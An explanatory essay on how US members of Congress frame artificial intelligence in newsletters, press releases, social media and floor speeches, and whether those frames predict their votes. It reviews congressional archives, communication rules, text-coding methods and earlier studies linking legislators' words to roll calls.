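# How members of the US Congress describe AI to their constituents, and whether it predicts their votes

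## What members of Congress send to constituents, and how their words and votes are recorded

Members of the United States Congress describe artificial intelligence (AI) to the public in several ways. Some write that it will create jobs or eliminate them. Others write about a contest with China that the United States has to win, deepfakes and children's safety, data centers that raise electricity bills, or a technology that could one day kill a great many people. Political scientists call a way of describing an issue a frame. A frame defines the problem, and so affects which remedies seem to fit. Researchers can test whether members' frames predict their votes because congressional offices publish most of what they send and both chambers record many votes by name, although both records have gaps that are not random.

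Congress has 100 senators and 435 voting representatives, each with an office and publicly paid staff. Anything a member's office issues counts as official communication. A member's re-election campaign has its own money, mailing lists and accounts, and the main archives of congressional text exclude campaign material.

### The four channels

A press release is a short announcement, typically about a new bill, a letter to an agency or a federal grant. A member's communications staff write it for journalists and post it on the member's website. Derek Willis, a data journalist at the University of Maryland who collects these releases, told the Congressional Data Coalition that he finds them more formal and more even in tone than mass e-mails or social media posts (*Congress Press, a collection of congressional press releases*).

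Members of Congress e-mail newsletters to their constituents. Lindsey Cormack, a political scientist at the Stevens Institute of Technology, has collected these newsletters since 2009. In *How Congress communicates*, an interview with Grossmann (2023), she pointed out that a newsletter can cover unrelated topics, so a member can put the opening of a local business next to an account of a vote, which would be odd in a floor speech. She thinks newsletters are meant for constituents, who tend to be older, and that donors pay little attention to them. When the Congressional Institute surveyed congressional offices, 45% ranked e-mail newsletters as their most important platform, 39% chose Facebook, and only 8% chose Twitter (now X), although about 92% used it.

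Annelise Russell, a University of Kentucky political scientist who studies congressional tweets, told Grossmann that members use Twitter to reach journalists and the people who book guests for cable news, and Facebook for town halls and local matters. A member could reasonably stress China on Twitter and power bills on Facebook, so a study that collects posts from only one would misjudge the member's emphasis. House offices often assign posting to someone who also handles policy issues, while Senate offices usually have at least one person who does only digital work.

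Members deliver floor speeches in the House or Senate chamber, usually from a text that staff helped draft. The live audience is small, so offices post clips online to reach more people.

The Congressional Research Service (2016), which advises Congress, noted that members can use electronic channels to reach large numbers of citizens who are not their constituents. A post on X is therefore not strictly a message to constituents.

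### The line between official mail and campaigning

Members have long been able to send informational letters at public expense under the frank, a signature that replaces a stamp. Each chamber writes its own rules for paper mail and now has similar rules for electronic messages.

The House Communications Standards Commission's *The House of Representatives Communications Standards Manual* (2024) sets the current rules for House offices. Everything an office sends must relate to official business. The office may not ask for votes or money, endorse candidates, urge readers to lobby for a bill, or use deepfakes to misrepresent people. It may criticize an ideology but may not disparage a person or speculate about anyone's motives. A House newsletter can therefore warn that AI will raise electricity bills, but it cannot accuse a colleague of selling out to data center companies. However, the commission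 may allow unedited footage of a floor speech even if it would break other content rules, so harsher language can still reach constituents.

House offices also need the commission's approval, in the form of an "advisory opinion", before they send substantially the same unsolicited message to 500 or more people or spend $500 or more on a digital one. The Committee on House Administration traces the requirement to an appropriations act for fiscal year 1991. Messages to subscribers, releases to the media and ordinary social media posts don't need approval.

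A House office may not send unsolicited mass communications or run digital advertisements during a blackout period, the 60 days ending on the date of a primary or general election in which the member is a candidate. The blackout for the 2026 general election starts on September 4, according to the House Communications Standards Commission. In 2018 the period was 90 days, according to the House notice *2017-2018 Election Blackout Dates*, so comparing raw message counts across election years can mislead. Subscribed newsletters and news releases continue throughout the blackout, so the archives keep growing until election day.

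The Senate Rules Committee's *U.S. Senate Internet Services and Technology Resources Usage Rules* (2015) places similar limits on senators. A senator's official account must carry the title "U.S. Senator" and the senator's last name. In the 60 days before an election the senator faces, the office may not run online petitions or opinion polls, or send unsolicited mass e-mail. It may still post to voluntary followers, because the committee treats those posts as solicited. The rules for paper mail are stricter. Under the Senate Ethics Committee's *Franking, Mass Mailing, and Letterhead*, a mass mailing may not be partisan or average more than eight references to the senator per page, and mass mailings must stop for 60 days before every federal general election, whether or not the senator is on the ballot.

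The House Ethics Committee's *Updated Rules Regarding Providing a Hyperlink from Campaign Websites to Official Websites* (2025) lets campaign websites link to official ones using pre-approved wording, but forbids official websites from linking to campaign websites.

Cormack told Grossmann that official e-mail is often plainly partisan without punishment, and that in more than a handful of cases she had caught addresses from official mailing lists ending up on campaign lists. The official record is calmer than campaign mail but still political, which is part of why it is worth studying.

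### The archives and their gaps

Cormack's archive, DCinbox, is the main source for newsletters. She began it as a graduate student after learning that the Library of Congress was printing the e-mails on paper, and she collects them by subscribing to every member's list. In The Conversation, she counted more than 184,000 newsletters, with about 30 more arriving each day. *Politicians' e-newsletters to their constituents*, published later in The Loop, put the total above 200,000. Cormack (2023) offers the collection as monthly downloads, and other scholars use it heavily. Hunt and Miler (2023), for instance, analyzed nearly 90,000 House newsletters from 2009 to 2020.

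DCinbox excludes campaign e-mail and paper mail, and because it relies on subscriptions, it presumably misses messages that offices send only to selected non-subscribers. For the House, a public database of the House Communications Standards Commission's advisory opinions on the Clerk's website partly fills this gap. Republicans have also sent more newsletters than Democrats in almost every month since Cormack started counting, so a simple tally of messages gives Republican phrasing extra weight.

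There are two collections of press releases. Congress Press, built by Willis, spans 26 years, more than 860 members and nearly 675,000 releases, each with its full text and the member's congressional identifier. It joins an older import to a newer set gathered by programs from members' websites. Czuma (2026), in *The em-dash em-beds in Congress*, found that punctuation is recorded differently in the two parts, which meet around 2020, a year with very thin coverage in the newer set. Czuma therefore used only 2021 to 2025, which still left 146,239 releases from 480 offices. Coverage also grows over the years, so a rising count of AI releases may partly reflect better collection. Counts for past years can also change. SELECT *'s *Irregular Order* (2026), a newsletter on congressional data, reported that an improvement to the collecting software in mid-2026 added to the number of releases.

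The other collection, Capitol Releases, is the work of the journalist Trevor Brown. It started with senators only and since May 2026 has covered both chambers. According to Capitol Releases' *About & methodology*, it tracks all 100 senators and 429 representatives, mainly from January 1, 2025, and includes statements, letters and op-eds as well as releases. It keeps copies of pages that offices delete, including any about AI. When a seat changes hands, it does not go back to collect the predecessor's releases. It does not include votes. It lists a few offices, including that of Representative Jim Jordan of Ohio, as expected to yield no records, so a member's absence from the archive does not necessarily mean the member was silent.

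Floor speeches go into the *Congressional Record*, which *A User's Guide to the Congressional Record* (Amer 2008) describes as a substantially verbatim account. It is not fully verbatim because members may insert remarks they never spoke, and House members may ask permission to "revise and extend" what they did say. The printers set undelivered material in a different typeface, according to the Congressional Research Service, and most of the House's undelivered material appears in a section called Extensions of Remarks. Plain-text copies can lose the typeface that distinguishes speeches from insertions. Social media posts have the weakest record of the four channels. Collections of congressional tweets go back to June 2017 but have gaps, and a member may run official, personal and campaign accounts at the same time.

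### Frames, and how researchers find them in a text

Suppose a representative plainly reports, "Today I voted for a bill on artificial intelligence." The table shows that invented sentence rewritten in five frames.

| Frame | The same news | Remedies that seem to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | "Today I voted to train our workers for the jobs AI creates and to help those it replaces." | Retraining, aid for displaced workers |
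| China-race | "Today I voted to keep America ahead of China in AI." | Lighter rules at home, export controls |
| Harms | "Today I voted to stop predators from using AI to make fake images of our children." | Bans, lawsuits, duties on platforms |
| Catastrophe | "Today I voted to keep AI from escaping human control and costing millions of lives." | Mandatory testing, licensing, a halt |
| Power-cost | "Today I voted to make data centers, not your family, pay for the power AI uses." | Utility rules, limits on construction |

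Members who use the same frame can take different positions. The jobs frame covers both the member who promises new work and the member who fears layoffs, and the China-race frame can support deregulation as easily as tighter export controls. Frame also differs from tone. Jeremy Merrill's analysis for the *Washington Post*, which FlowingData summarized, tracked how positive or negative politicians' messages about data centers were, while a study of frames would classify those messages by the problem they described. Members do consider which frame to use. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, argued in Axios' *AI+ Government* that average Americans are too worried about affordability to care much about AI's promise.

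Researchers can compare members who send different numbers of messages by using the frame share, the fraction of a member's AI messages that use a given frame. If a senator sends 20 messages about AI and 8 of them invoke competition with China, the China-race share is 40%. One message can use two frames, so a member's shares may add up to more than 100%.

There are too many texts to read by hand, often hundreds of thousands, so researchers automate the work in one of three ways. One is dictionary coding, which searches each text for a fixed list of words, such as "Beijing" or "outcompete" for the China-race frame. Anyone can inspect the list and repeat the count, but a list misses paraphrases and matches words used for unrelated reasons. Capitol Releases' *Trending* page ranks the words in release titles that tilt most toward one party, and the top words are largely members' own names. "Tuberville"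 occurs in 453 Republican titles and 4 Democratic ones. A program could use such names to tell the parties apart without detecting any difference in their ideas. Cormack also finds that Republicans repeat one another's phrases more than Democrats do, so a word list may detect a shared Republican slogan more reliably than the same idea when Democrats word it in different ways.

A trained classifier starts from texts that people have already labeled, perhaps a few thousand. It learns which patterns of words go with which label and then labels the remaining texts. In model coding, a researcher gives a large language model the text and a written definition of each frame, and asks which frames apply. This method needs far fewer labeled examples and handles paraphrase better, but it introduces errors of its own.

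All three need checking against human coders. The obvious check, the percentage of texts on which machine and human agree, can be misleadingly high when a frame is rare. Suppose a human assigns the catastrophe frame to 10 of 100 releases, and the machine also picks 10, but only 5 of them are the same. The two agree on 90 releases, the 5 shared picks and the 85 that both left out, but a machine that never assigned the frame would also agree with the human on 90. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Here *p*ₑ is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. The machine that never assigns the frame gets 0. Researchers also report precision (the share of the machine's picks that were right) and recall (the share of the human's picks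 that the machine found), both 50% here.

Even simple measures can fail such tests. Before counting punctuation, Czuma needed to remove the opening line that gives a release's city and state. In 300 releases read by hand, the program removed 122 of 123 such lines correctly. But an automatic check of the whole collection found a suspicious dash near the start of about 5% of the cleaned texts, above the 2% limit Czuma had set in advance.

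### What counts as a vote, and what leaves no trace

Roll-call votes are the clearest record of how members voted, because the clerk records each member's choice by name. Congress.gov, the official legislative website, now supplies House votes as machine-readable data, which makes them easier to use. The Constitution lets one-fifth of the members present demand a roll-call vote. Otherwise the chamber can decide by voice vote, in which members call out aye or no, the presiding officer judges which side won, and no list of names exists. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)*, House committees also begin with a voice vote, after which any member may ask for a recorded one.

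Two other Senate procedures make it hard to infer senators' positions from the record. Cloture, the vote to end debate, takes 60 votes for most bills. It is a roll call vote, but a senator can support cloture and then oppose the bill, or vote against cloture out of anger about amendments. Under unanimous consent, a senator asks the chamber to pass a bill without a vote, and it passes if nobody objects. The record then doesn't show whether most senators favored the bill or had even heard of it.

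Cosponsorship, formally adding one's name to a colleague's bill, is the other common signal. It takes little effort and commits the member to nothing, but it is available even for bills that never reach the floor. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) described Democrats' bills on data centers as still waiting for Republican cosponsors. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Some Congressional Lawmakers Have Attempted To Push Back Against AI Data Centers* found that several bills to restrict the centers had not moved beyond introduction. When a bill stalls there, the public can see who sponsored and cosponsored it but not where other members stand. A missing name may mean opposition, indifference or a staff that never got round to it.

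Roll calls are an unrepresentative sample for the same reason. Party leaders largely decide what reaches the floor, uncontroversial bills often pass without a record of how each member voted, and an AI provision may be part of a thousand-page defense or budget bill that members support or oppose on other grounds. The remaining votes tend to be open party disputes, where a forecast from party alone, the party baseline, is already hard to beat.

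Predicting a vote from a member's words here means forecasting it from earlier texts. The words need not have caused the vote. A representative from a district full of new data centers may write about electricity bills and vote against the industry because angry constituents prompted both. Or the member may have decided months before and used the newsletter to prepare readers for the vote. The forecast would be useful in either case. A newsletter sent the morning after a roll call to explain the vote is not a forecast, however well the two match.

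## What was known about legislators' words and votes before AI became an issue

Political scientists were comparing members' public statements with their votes decades before either chamber took up AI. Much of this work builds on two books from the 1970s, one of which is David Mayhew's *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974). Mayhew assumed that members want above all to win re-election, and he described three things they do to win it. They advertise to make their names known and liked. They claim credit by persuading voters that they personally got something from the government, such as money for a bridge. They also take positions by stating judgments on things that people in politics care about. He argued that voters reward the statement itself, whether or not a law follows, and that a roll-call vote is another way of making a statement.

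Richard Fenno followed 18 members of Congress in their districts over eight years and called the method "soaking and poking", according to Zuckerman (2010, *democrats republicans and appropriators*, a blog post about a talk on the subject). Fenno's *Home Style* (1978) describes how members present themselves in person, use their offices to help constituents, and explain what they do in Washington. Constituents will put up with some votes they dislike from members who earn their trust this way.

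The two books lead to different expectations about a representative who writes in a newsletter that AI threatens her constituents' jobs. If such statements don't constrain votes, she can gain support from readers who share the worry and still vote with her party, because few of them will ever check the roll call. If they do constrain votes, the newsletter makes it riskier for her to vote against her stated position, because an opponent can quote it and constituents who trusted her may stop. Under either expectation, Democrats and Republicans will differ in both what they say and how they vote, so the two expectations can only be told apart by comparing members of the same party. If statements constrain votes, a Republican who has warned about job losses should be more likely than one who hasn't to break with the party on a bill that the AI industry wants.

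### Press releases, and the senators who stay quiet

Following members around is expensive, and 18 of them may not resemble the rest. For *Appropriators not Position Takers* (2013), Justin Grimmer, a political scientist at Stanford, instead collected all 64,033 press releases that Senate offices issued from 2005 to 2007, an average of 212 per senator per year. A statistical model sorted the releases into 44 topics by the words they had in common and estimated how each senator divided attention among the topics. Grimmer and his assistants then read samples and marked which topics senators used to take positions (the Iraq war, immigration) and which they used to claim credit for spending (transportation grants, money for fire departments).

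He subtracted each senator's share of position-taking releases from the share that claimed credit. Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat from heavily Democratic Rhode Island, took positions in 54% of his releases and claimed credit in 7%. Jon Tester, a Democrat from Republican-leaning Montana, favored credit by 27 percentage points. Among Republicans, Orrin Hatch of Utah favored positions by 23 points, and Mike DeWine of Ohio, a swing state, favored credit by 64. Across the Senate, senators whose states gave their party's presidential candidate 60% of the two-party vote leaned about 6 points further toward position-taking than those whose states gave 50%, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 10 points.

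Grimmer then used roll-call votes to place every senator on separate scales for immigration, domestic surveillance and Iraq, and compared their positions with polling from their states. Where public support for tighter immigration rules was 10 percentage points higher, the senator with the most liberal voting record on immigration devoted 2.4 points less of their press releases to the issue, while conservative senators devoted 3.5 points more. So senators whose votes were unpopular at home tended to discuss the issue less. During 18 weeks when the Iraq war was especially prominent, the most ideologically extreme senators were almost twice as likely as their more moderate colleagues to take a position on it.

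Party labels already predict the votes of loyal and extreme members quite well. They are worse at predicting the votes of moderates and members from states that lean the other way, and Grimmer found that these members put out the least text about contested issues. A study that computes frame shares only for members who discuss AI would leave some of them out, and would tend to overstate how well words predict votes across the whole chamber. The results also depend on which channel is studied. About 36% of the press releases claimed credit for spending, but only 4% of Senate floor speeches did, so the same senator can seem focused on securing funds in press releases and on debating policy in speeches.

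### One vote, two explanations

On June 7, 2007, the Senate failed to end debate on an immigration bill that both Democrats and Republicans had helped to block. Grimmer (2013), in *Why Presentational Styles Matter for Dyadic Representation*, recounts how senators who emphasized policy in their communications used press releases to tell constituents about the vote and defend their side of it. A press release reaches supporters and opponents alike. Grose, Malhotra and Van Houweling (2015), in *Explaining Explanations*, used the same legislative fight to study what senators write when they know whether they are addressing a supporter or an opponent.

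Each of the 100 senators received two letters, each from a constituent in the senator's state, one supporting immigration reform and the other opposing it. Every senator got the same wording, so any difference between an office's two replies had to come from the office.

Senators were as likely to answer people who disagreed with them as people who agreed, and as likely to disclose how they had voted, but the rest of the letter differed. When senators who had voted to advance the reform wrote to opponents of immigration, they disclosed the vote but were more likely to mention amendments to spend more on border security or to voice support for enforcement. When senators who had voted against it wrote to supporters of immigration, they disclosed that vote and then described efforts to reunite families or admit more skilled workers. Grose and colleagues call this compensating.

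In a second experiment, they gave ordinary people some of the actual replies, assigned at random. Readers were more likely to support a senator whose letter compensated than one whose letter only stated a position on the main vote. Many readers of the compensating letters misreported how the senator had voted, although the letters stated the vote.

Both expectations get some support here. Senators didn't lie about a recorded vote, even to people it would annoy, so the vote did constrain what they wrote. But they stressed different topics to different readers, and a researcher who saw only one reply could easily have guessed the wrong vote. A senator could do the same after a vote on AI, writing about deepfakes to a worried parent and about China to a chip company. None of the archives would include those letters. They do include newsletters and press releases, but this kind of tailoring is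 harder there.

Members may risk less by stating their positions plainly than the compensating letters suggest. Governing, a magazine about state and local government, reported an experiment in which Midwestern legislators wrote to voters about their positions on issues such as decriminalizing marijuana and driver's licenses for undocumented immigrants. Polls before and after showed opinion moving roughly 5% toward the legislators' positions, and the legislators' favorability didn't fall even among people who still disagreed. This weakens one version of the binding argument. If taking an unpopular position does legislators little harm, explaining a change of position may not harm them much either, though the experiment didn't test reversals.

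### Speeches and votes inside one party

Comparing legislators' words with their votes directly requires many of both, from the same people on the same subject. *Estimating intra-party preferences* (Schwarz, Traber and Benoit, 2015) uses debates in Switzerland's lower house, the National Council, which held 66 recorded votes in 2002 and 2003 while considering whether to phase out nuclear power. Leaders in some parliaments keep likely dissenters from speaking, but Swiss leaders have little power to do so because any member who proposes an amendment gets five minutes to defend it. The study covers 275 speeches by 30 legislators from six parties and excludes speeches that weren't in German.

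Each legislator received two positions on a line, one based on votes and one based on speeches. The model for votes puts two people close together if they usually vote the same way. The program for speeches, Wordfish, puts two speakers close together if they use words at similar rates. Wordfish needs no labeled examples, so nobody had to decide beforehand which words were anti-nuclear.

Legislators' positions estimated from their speeches and from their votes correlated at 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match, but the match was less consistent within parties. On the center-right, where members often voted against their party, a legislator's speeches and votes gave about the same position. The Social Democrats and Greens voted almost as a bloc, but their speeches put them at a range of positions. Some had probably picked up the other side's technical and economic vocabulary while arguing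 against it, and there was no sign that any of them secretly favored nuclear power.

Referendums in May 2003 helped explain the spread. Support for a nuclear phaseout ranged from 23% in Aargau, the canton with three of the country's five reactors, to 52% in the city of Basel. Schwarz and colleagues held each legislator's votes, party, age and sex constant, and found that every extra percentage point of local support went with speeches 0.016 units closer to the anti-nuclear end of a scale about 2.5 units wide. The 29-point gap between Aargau and Basel therefore corresponds to 0.46 units. When they tried to predict votes in the same way, local opinion made no significant difference, and legislators voted with their parties.

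This is the clearest evidence that legislators' words can be a poor guide to their votes, but it comes from 30 people in one debate, and the confidence interval around the 0.016 estimate only just excludes zero. It also suggests that members' words match their votes when leaders leave them alone, as on the Swiss center-right. When leaders can hold a party together, differences in what its members say reveal something about their districts but little about the coming vote. Recorded votes in Congress on which leaders demand loyalty should therefore be hard to predict from newsletters.

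### Millions of messages from Congress

*Measuring Partisanship and Representation in Online Congressional Communications* (Kistner, Heseltine and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest collection of congressional messages. The collection holds about 4.7 million tweets, 2.4 million Facebook posts and 184,000 newsletters, written by 1,034 members from 2009 to 2022. The newsletters come from Cormack's collection. The social media posts come from campaign and personal accounts as well as official ones.

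Each message gets a partisanship score. The method imagines that a writer draws each word from one of two vocabularies, a Republican one with probability π and a Democratic one with probability 1 − π. The chance of seeing a particular word *w* is then

P(*w*) = π · P(*w* | Republican) + (1 − π) · P(*w* | Democratic).

A computer estimates the Democratic and Republican vocabularies from the messages of each Congress, then finds the Republican share, π, that best fits a given message. The score is 2π − 1, which ranges from −1 for purely Democratic language to 1 for purely Republican language. A message with π = 0.8 scores 0.6. "Border crisis" raises the score and "pathway to citizenship" lowers it.

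To check the scores, Kistner and colleagues averaged them for each member and compared the averages with DW-NOMINATE, a widely used scale that places members by their roll-call votes. The correlation was 0.91, but party differences alone can produce a correlation that high. Suppose half the members are Democrats who average −0.4 on a scale of votes, the other half are Republicans who average 0.4, and the standard deviation within each party is 0.15. A text score that reflected only the member's party would correlate with votes at 0.4 / √(0.4² + 0.15²), or about 0.94, even though it could not predict differences in votes within either party.

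The correlations within each party are therefore more informative, and they ranged from 0.22 to 0.49 when Kistner and colleagues compared the text scores with measures based on votes, donors, support for the president and issue statements on members' websites. The highest, 0.49, was between Republicans' words and their votes, so the words account for about a quarter of the variation in Republicans' voting records.

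Some of the mismatch may come from the votes. Members of the Squad, the group of left-wing House Democrats that includes Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, rank between 15th and 170th most left-leaning of 447 House Democrats by text. By roll-call votes they rank between 282nd and 379th, on the moderate side of their party. They sometimes vote against Democratic bills for not going far enough, and a scale based only on yes and no votes puts them near the Republicans who voted no for the opposite reason. The same ambiguity affects any test of AI frames against a single roll call.

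In the collection, members who cosponsored more bills from the other party also sounded more bipartisan. For every additional 10 percentage points in the share of cosponsored bills that came from the other party, the share of a member's messages attacking that party was 3 to 4 points lower. Kistner and colleagues conclude that, at least in aggregate, members do what they say. However, they used behavior to predict messages and took both from the same two-year Congress, so they tested whether words and actions were consistent, not whether words predict later actions.

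From 2011 to 2022 the average Republican's language became more partisan by 0.42 standard deviations per Congress, while Republican voting moved toward the extreme by only 0.05. That gap would be odd if words tightly constrained votes, or the reverse. Democrats' language showed no significant trend by the main method. A second method found one, but Republicans' language still changed about twice as much. Social media may help explain why language changed faster than votes. Tweets attacking the other party drew 60% more likes and 80% more retweets than a member's average tweet, which gives an office that watches those counts a motive to sharpen its language without changing any votes. Kistner and colleagues leave open whether offices respond this way.

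A second study, *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging* (Le Mens and Gallego 2024), used language models instead of word counts. Le Mens and Gallego took 100 random tweets from each of 98 senators who served in 2021 and 2022 and asked models such as GPT-4 to rate each tweet from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right). They left out tweets without political content and averaged the ratings of the rest for each senator. The averages from the best models correlated with the senators' roll-call scores for the same Congress at more than 0.90. They also report high correlations within each party, higher than those from classifiers trained on hundreds of thousands of tweets.

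This is the best evidence that a member's words carry information about votes beyond the party label. It isn't a forecast, because the tweets came from the whole two years, and many must have followed the votes or explained them. The models may also have seen some of these tweets, or news about the members who wrote them, in training. To guard against that, Le Mens and Gallego ran a separate test that compared the models' ratings of 899 newer tweets with those of human readers. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.92 overall, but only at 0.68 among Democrats' tweets and 0.66 among Republicans', so telling members of the same party apart is harder even when the task is to match human readings rather than predict votes.

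### Foreign policy and China

Unlike those two studies, a University of Maryland dissertation follows a particular subject, as a study of AI frames must. *All Talk, No Action?* (Gawehns 2025) counts foreign-policy words in House newsletters from 2009 to 2022 and compares them with the foreign-policy bills that the same members introduced. It has 2,786 observations, one for each member in each Congress.

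Gawehns expected members of the party out of the White House to talk more about foreign policy without writing more bills, because the president runs foreign policy and they can criticize it without consequence. Writing a bill takes staff time and few voters notice, so Gawehns expected that work to come from members with strong ideological commitments or interested constituents. Instead, Republicans paid more attention to foreign affairs than Democrats in both newsletters and bills, and being out of the White House explained only part of the gap. Gawehns suggests that Republicans treat the subject as their own. On trade, which affects jobs at home more directly, members' attention followed the interests of their districts.

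At the party level, talk and legislative effort were correlated. But introducing a bill is a much weaker commitment than voting on one, and most of these bills never reached a vote.

The closest precedent for AI is China. Kistner and colleagues found that "China" was among the words whose use rose most among Republicans between 2011–2012 and 2021–2022, along with "border" and "illegal". Democrats' biggest gains were in words like "climate" and "gun". Describing AI as a race with China therefore drew on language that was already partisan. If Republicans use this frame more and also vote differently on AI, party alone will make the frame appear to predict votes across the whole chamber.

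### How well computers forecast votes

Computer scientists have built programs to predict legislators' votes. *Party Matters* (Kornilova, Argyle and Eidelman, 2018) describes a typical model. It represents each legislator as a list of 25 numbers, adjusted to fit that legislator's past votes, and each bill as a second list, computed from the words of the bill's summary. The model multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products using fitted weights, and converts the total into the probability of a yes vote. It uses text from the bill but nothing that members told their constituents.

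They trained the model on 685,091 votes on 1,718 bills from 2005 to 2012, after dropping the 42% of bills whose votes were nearly unanimous. They then tested it on other bills from those years and on bills from the next two Congresses. The table shows the percentage of votes the model predicted correctly.

| Information about the bill | 2005–2012 | 2013–2014 | 2015–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always guess yes) | 68.3 | 65.9 | 61.1 |
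| Words of the summary | 81.1 | 77.6 | 69.8 |
| Share of sponsors from each party | 80.9 | 82.3 | 67.1 |
| Words and sponsors | 86.0 | 82.7 | 71.9 |

Every row except the first also uses the legislators' past votes, so the third row is close to a forecast from party and voting history. The gain from adding the words to it is modest and uneven, at 5 points on bills from the training years, less than half a point in 2013–2014 and nearly 5 points in 2015–2016. A slightly more elaborate way of reading the summaries raised the 2013–2014 figure to 83.6%. Votes in 2015–2016 were hard to predict with every version, which Kornilova and colleagues attribute to a split among House Republicans, when the conservative Freedom Caucus opposed the party's leadership. Party and past votes worked least well when a party was divided, which is also when a member's own statements might have helped.

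Later programs predict votes more accurately. *Political Actor Agent* (Li, Gong and Jiang, 2025) uses a language model to simulate each of 432 House members. For each member, the model receives a profile with the member's party and background, facts about the district, the bills the member sponsored and 20 past votes. It then considers what the member thinks best, what the district wants and what party leaders want. The program simulates the leaders first and includes their predicted votes in the simulations of other members. Tested on the most recent votes in a dataset starting in 2021, it was right 91% to 92% of the time.

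Li and colleagues removed parts of the profile to see which ones mattered. Accuracy fell from 91.8% to 83.4% without past votes, to 82.9% without personal information, including party, and only to 90.9% without facts about the district. It dropped by about one percentage point when they replaced names and bill numbers with random ones, which suggests that the model was not simply relying on memorized famous votes. But they took the members' biographies from Wikipedia in March 2024, after many of the votes, so some profiles may include information from after the votes.

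Li and colleagues' program uses no social media, but some competing models do, and their scores give a rough idea of how much members' own posts help. When 60% of the votes were available for training, a model that included tweets predicted 89.5% of votes correctly, compared with 87.8% for a similar model without them. The model with tweets was 1.1 points worse when 40% of the votes were available and 0.3 points worse when 20% were. The two models also differ in other ways, so tweets may not explain these gaps. Isolating the effect of tweets would require running the same program with and without them and comparing it with a forecast based on party alone, but Li and colleagues report neither.

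## 2017 to 2024: from innovation and ethics to a shared vocabulary of risk

In 2017 members of Congress seldom mentioned AI, and they most often described it as a source of innovation and growth. Over the next seven years they also came to describe it as a contest with China, a threat to privacy, a tool for making fake pornography, and a technology that might escape human control. The AI Index (2021), an annual report from Stanford University, found more than three times as many mentions of AI in the congressional record during the 116th Congress (2019–2020) as during the 115th (2017–2018). Recorded votes on AI bills stayed rare throughout. The period is therefore much more useful for studying how members talked about AI before their parties had settled positions on it than for testing whether that talk predicted their votes.

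### Members' tweets about AI, 2017 to 2019

The most detailed measurements of the early years come from *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), by Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University. Schiff identified Twitter accounts for 639 of the 645 people who served in the House or Senate from 2017 to 2019. He used each member's most-followed account, so some tweets may come from campaign or personal accounts.

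Members tweeted about 1.1 million times in those three years, and only 1,477 of the tweets, or roughly one in 750, were about AI. The AI tweets came from 291 members. More than half of Congress never tweeted about AI, and just 42 members tweeted about it ten times or more.

Schiff used dictionary coding twice, once to find the AI tweets and once to assign frames to them. For the first step, he started with 100 technical terms from an earlier study and added others that members used, such as "deepfakes". He kept a term if it appeared at least ten times and if, in his judgment, at least 75% of the tweets containing it were about AI. The final list is broad enough to include "algorithm", "facial recognition" and "self-driving", so a tweet about self-driving trucks counts as a tweet about AI.

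For the second step he made a word list for each of the three frames. The innovation list has words like "growth", "startup", "opportunity" and anything beginning with "innovat" or "invest". The ethics list includes "rights", "trust", and words beginning with "bias", "privac" or "safe". The competition list includes "arms race", "sputnik", "national security" and words beginning with "china" or "russia". A tweet needed only one matching word to count under a frame, and it could count under more than one frame. "We must invest in AI to stay ahead of China" would count under both innovation and competition.

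To check the lists, Schiff hand-coded 1,000 randomly chosen tweets by members. The lists rarely assigned a frame wrongly, but they missed some tweets that used one.

| Frame | Tweets found, 2017–2019 | Share of AI tweets | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 417 | 28.2% | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Ethics | 413 | 28.0% | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Competition | 187 | 12.7% | 0.98 | 0.79 |

Multiplying the number of tweets found by precision and dividing by recall gives a rough estimate of the true number. For competition, 187 × 0.98 / 0.79 is about 232 tweets, which raises its share from 12.7% to nearly 16%. The same correction raises ethics to between 31% and 32% and leaves innovation's share unchanged. The three counts in the table add up to 1,017, so at least 460 of the 1,477 tweets matched none of the lists. Perhaps many of these early messages did little more than mention AI or announce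 an event about it.

At the start of 2017, almost none of members' AI tweets used the ethics or competition frames. By the end of 2019, about a quarter used the competition frame and about half used the ethics frame, which had overtaken innovation. Innovation stayed between 20% and 50% for most of the period. Schiff found some support for both of his competing expectations, that economic and security arguments would dominate, as they usually do in technology policy, and that ethics would gain ground.

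The percentages are approximate. Schiff plotted two-month averages, and Congress sent only nine or ten AI tweets in an average week, so a typical point on his graph is based on about 80 tweets, and the early points probably on fewer. But a rise from almost nothing to half is too large to be noise.

The cause is less clear. Schiff reports frames for Congress as a whole, not by party. Democrats took control of the House in January 2019, so new members and new committee chairs could account for some of the growth in ethics tweets, even if returning members did not change how they talked. The word list may also have contributed. A member's hopeful promise that self-driving cars would make roads safer would count under ethics, because "safer" begins with "safe".

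### How the three frames compare with later ones

Schiff's lists don't line up neatly with the jobs, China-race, harms, catastrophe and power-cost frames that fit the debate of 2025 and 2026.

| Schiff's frame | Closest later frame | What doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Jobs, on the hopeful side | The list has growth and investment but not "jobs" or "workforce" |
| Ethics | Harms | The list also covers unemployment, human control and the environment |
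| Competition | China-race | The list also covers Russia, weapons and the armed forces |

The biggest mismatch concerns jobs. A representative who warned in 2019 that automation would displace truck drivers would count under ethics, and one who praised the growth AI would bring to her district would count under innovation. One who only promised "AI jobs" would count under neither. Researchers can't calculate the share of tweets about jobs from Schiff's published totals, although they could recode the tweets.

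Schiff's study has no separate word list for catastrophe. A tweet about losing "human control" of AI would fall under ethics, along with tweets about biased hiring software. Schiff notes that an "AI safety" frame, which includes some concern about human extinction, became more prominent in the 2020s, after the period he studied. The study has no power-cost frame either, and the nearest words, "environmental" and "sustainable", are also listed under ethics. So the finding that half of AI tweets used the ethics frame in late 2019 can't be compared directly with a later figure for the harms frame, because the two measure different things.

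### Whether the public led Congress

Schiff mainly wanted to know whether members were following the public's lead on AI. Many governments, companies and advocacy groups had called for the public to have a say in AI policy, and he expected it to have the most influence on the ethics of AI, where people can report being misjudged by a machine. He collected 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI to represent the public and 5,773 *New York Times* articles to represent the media.

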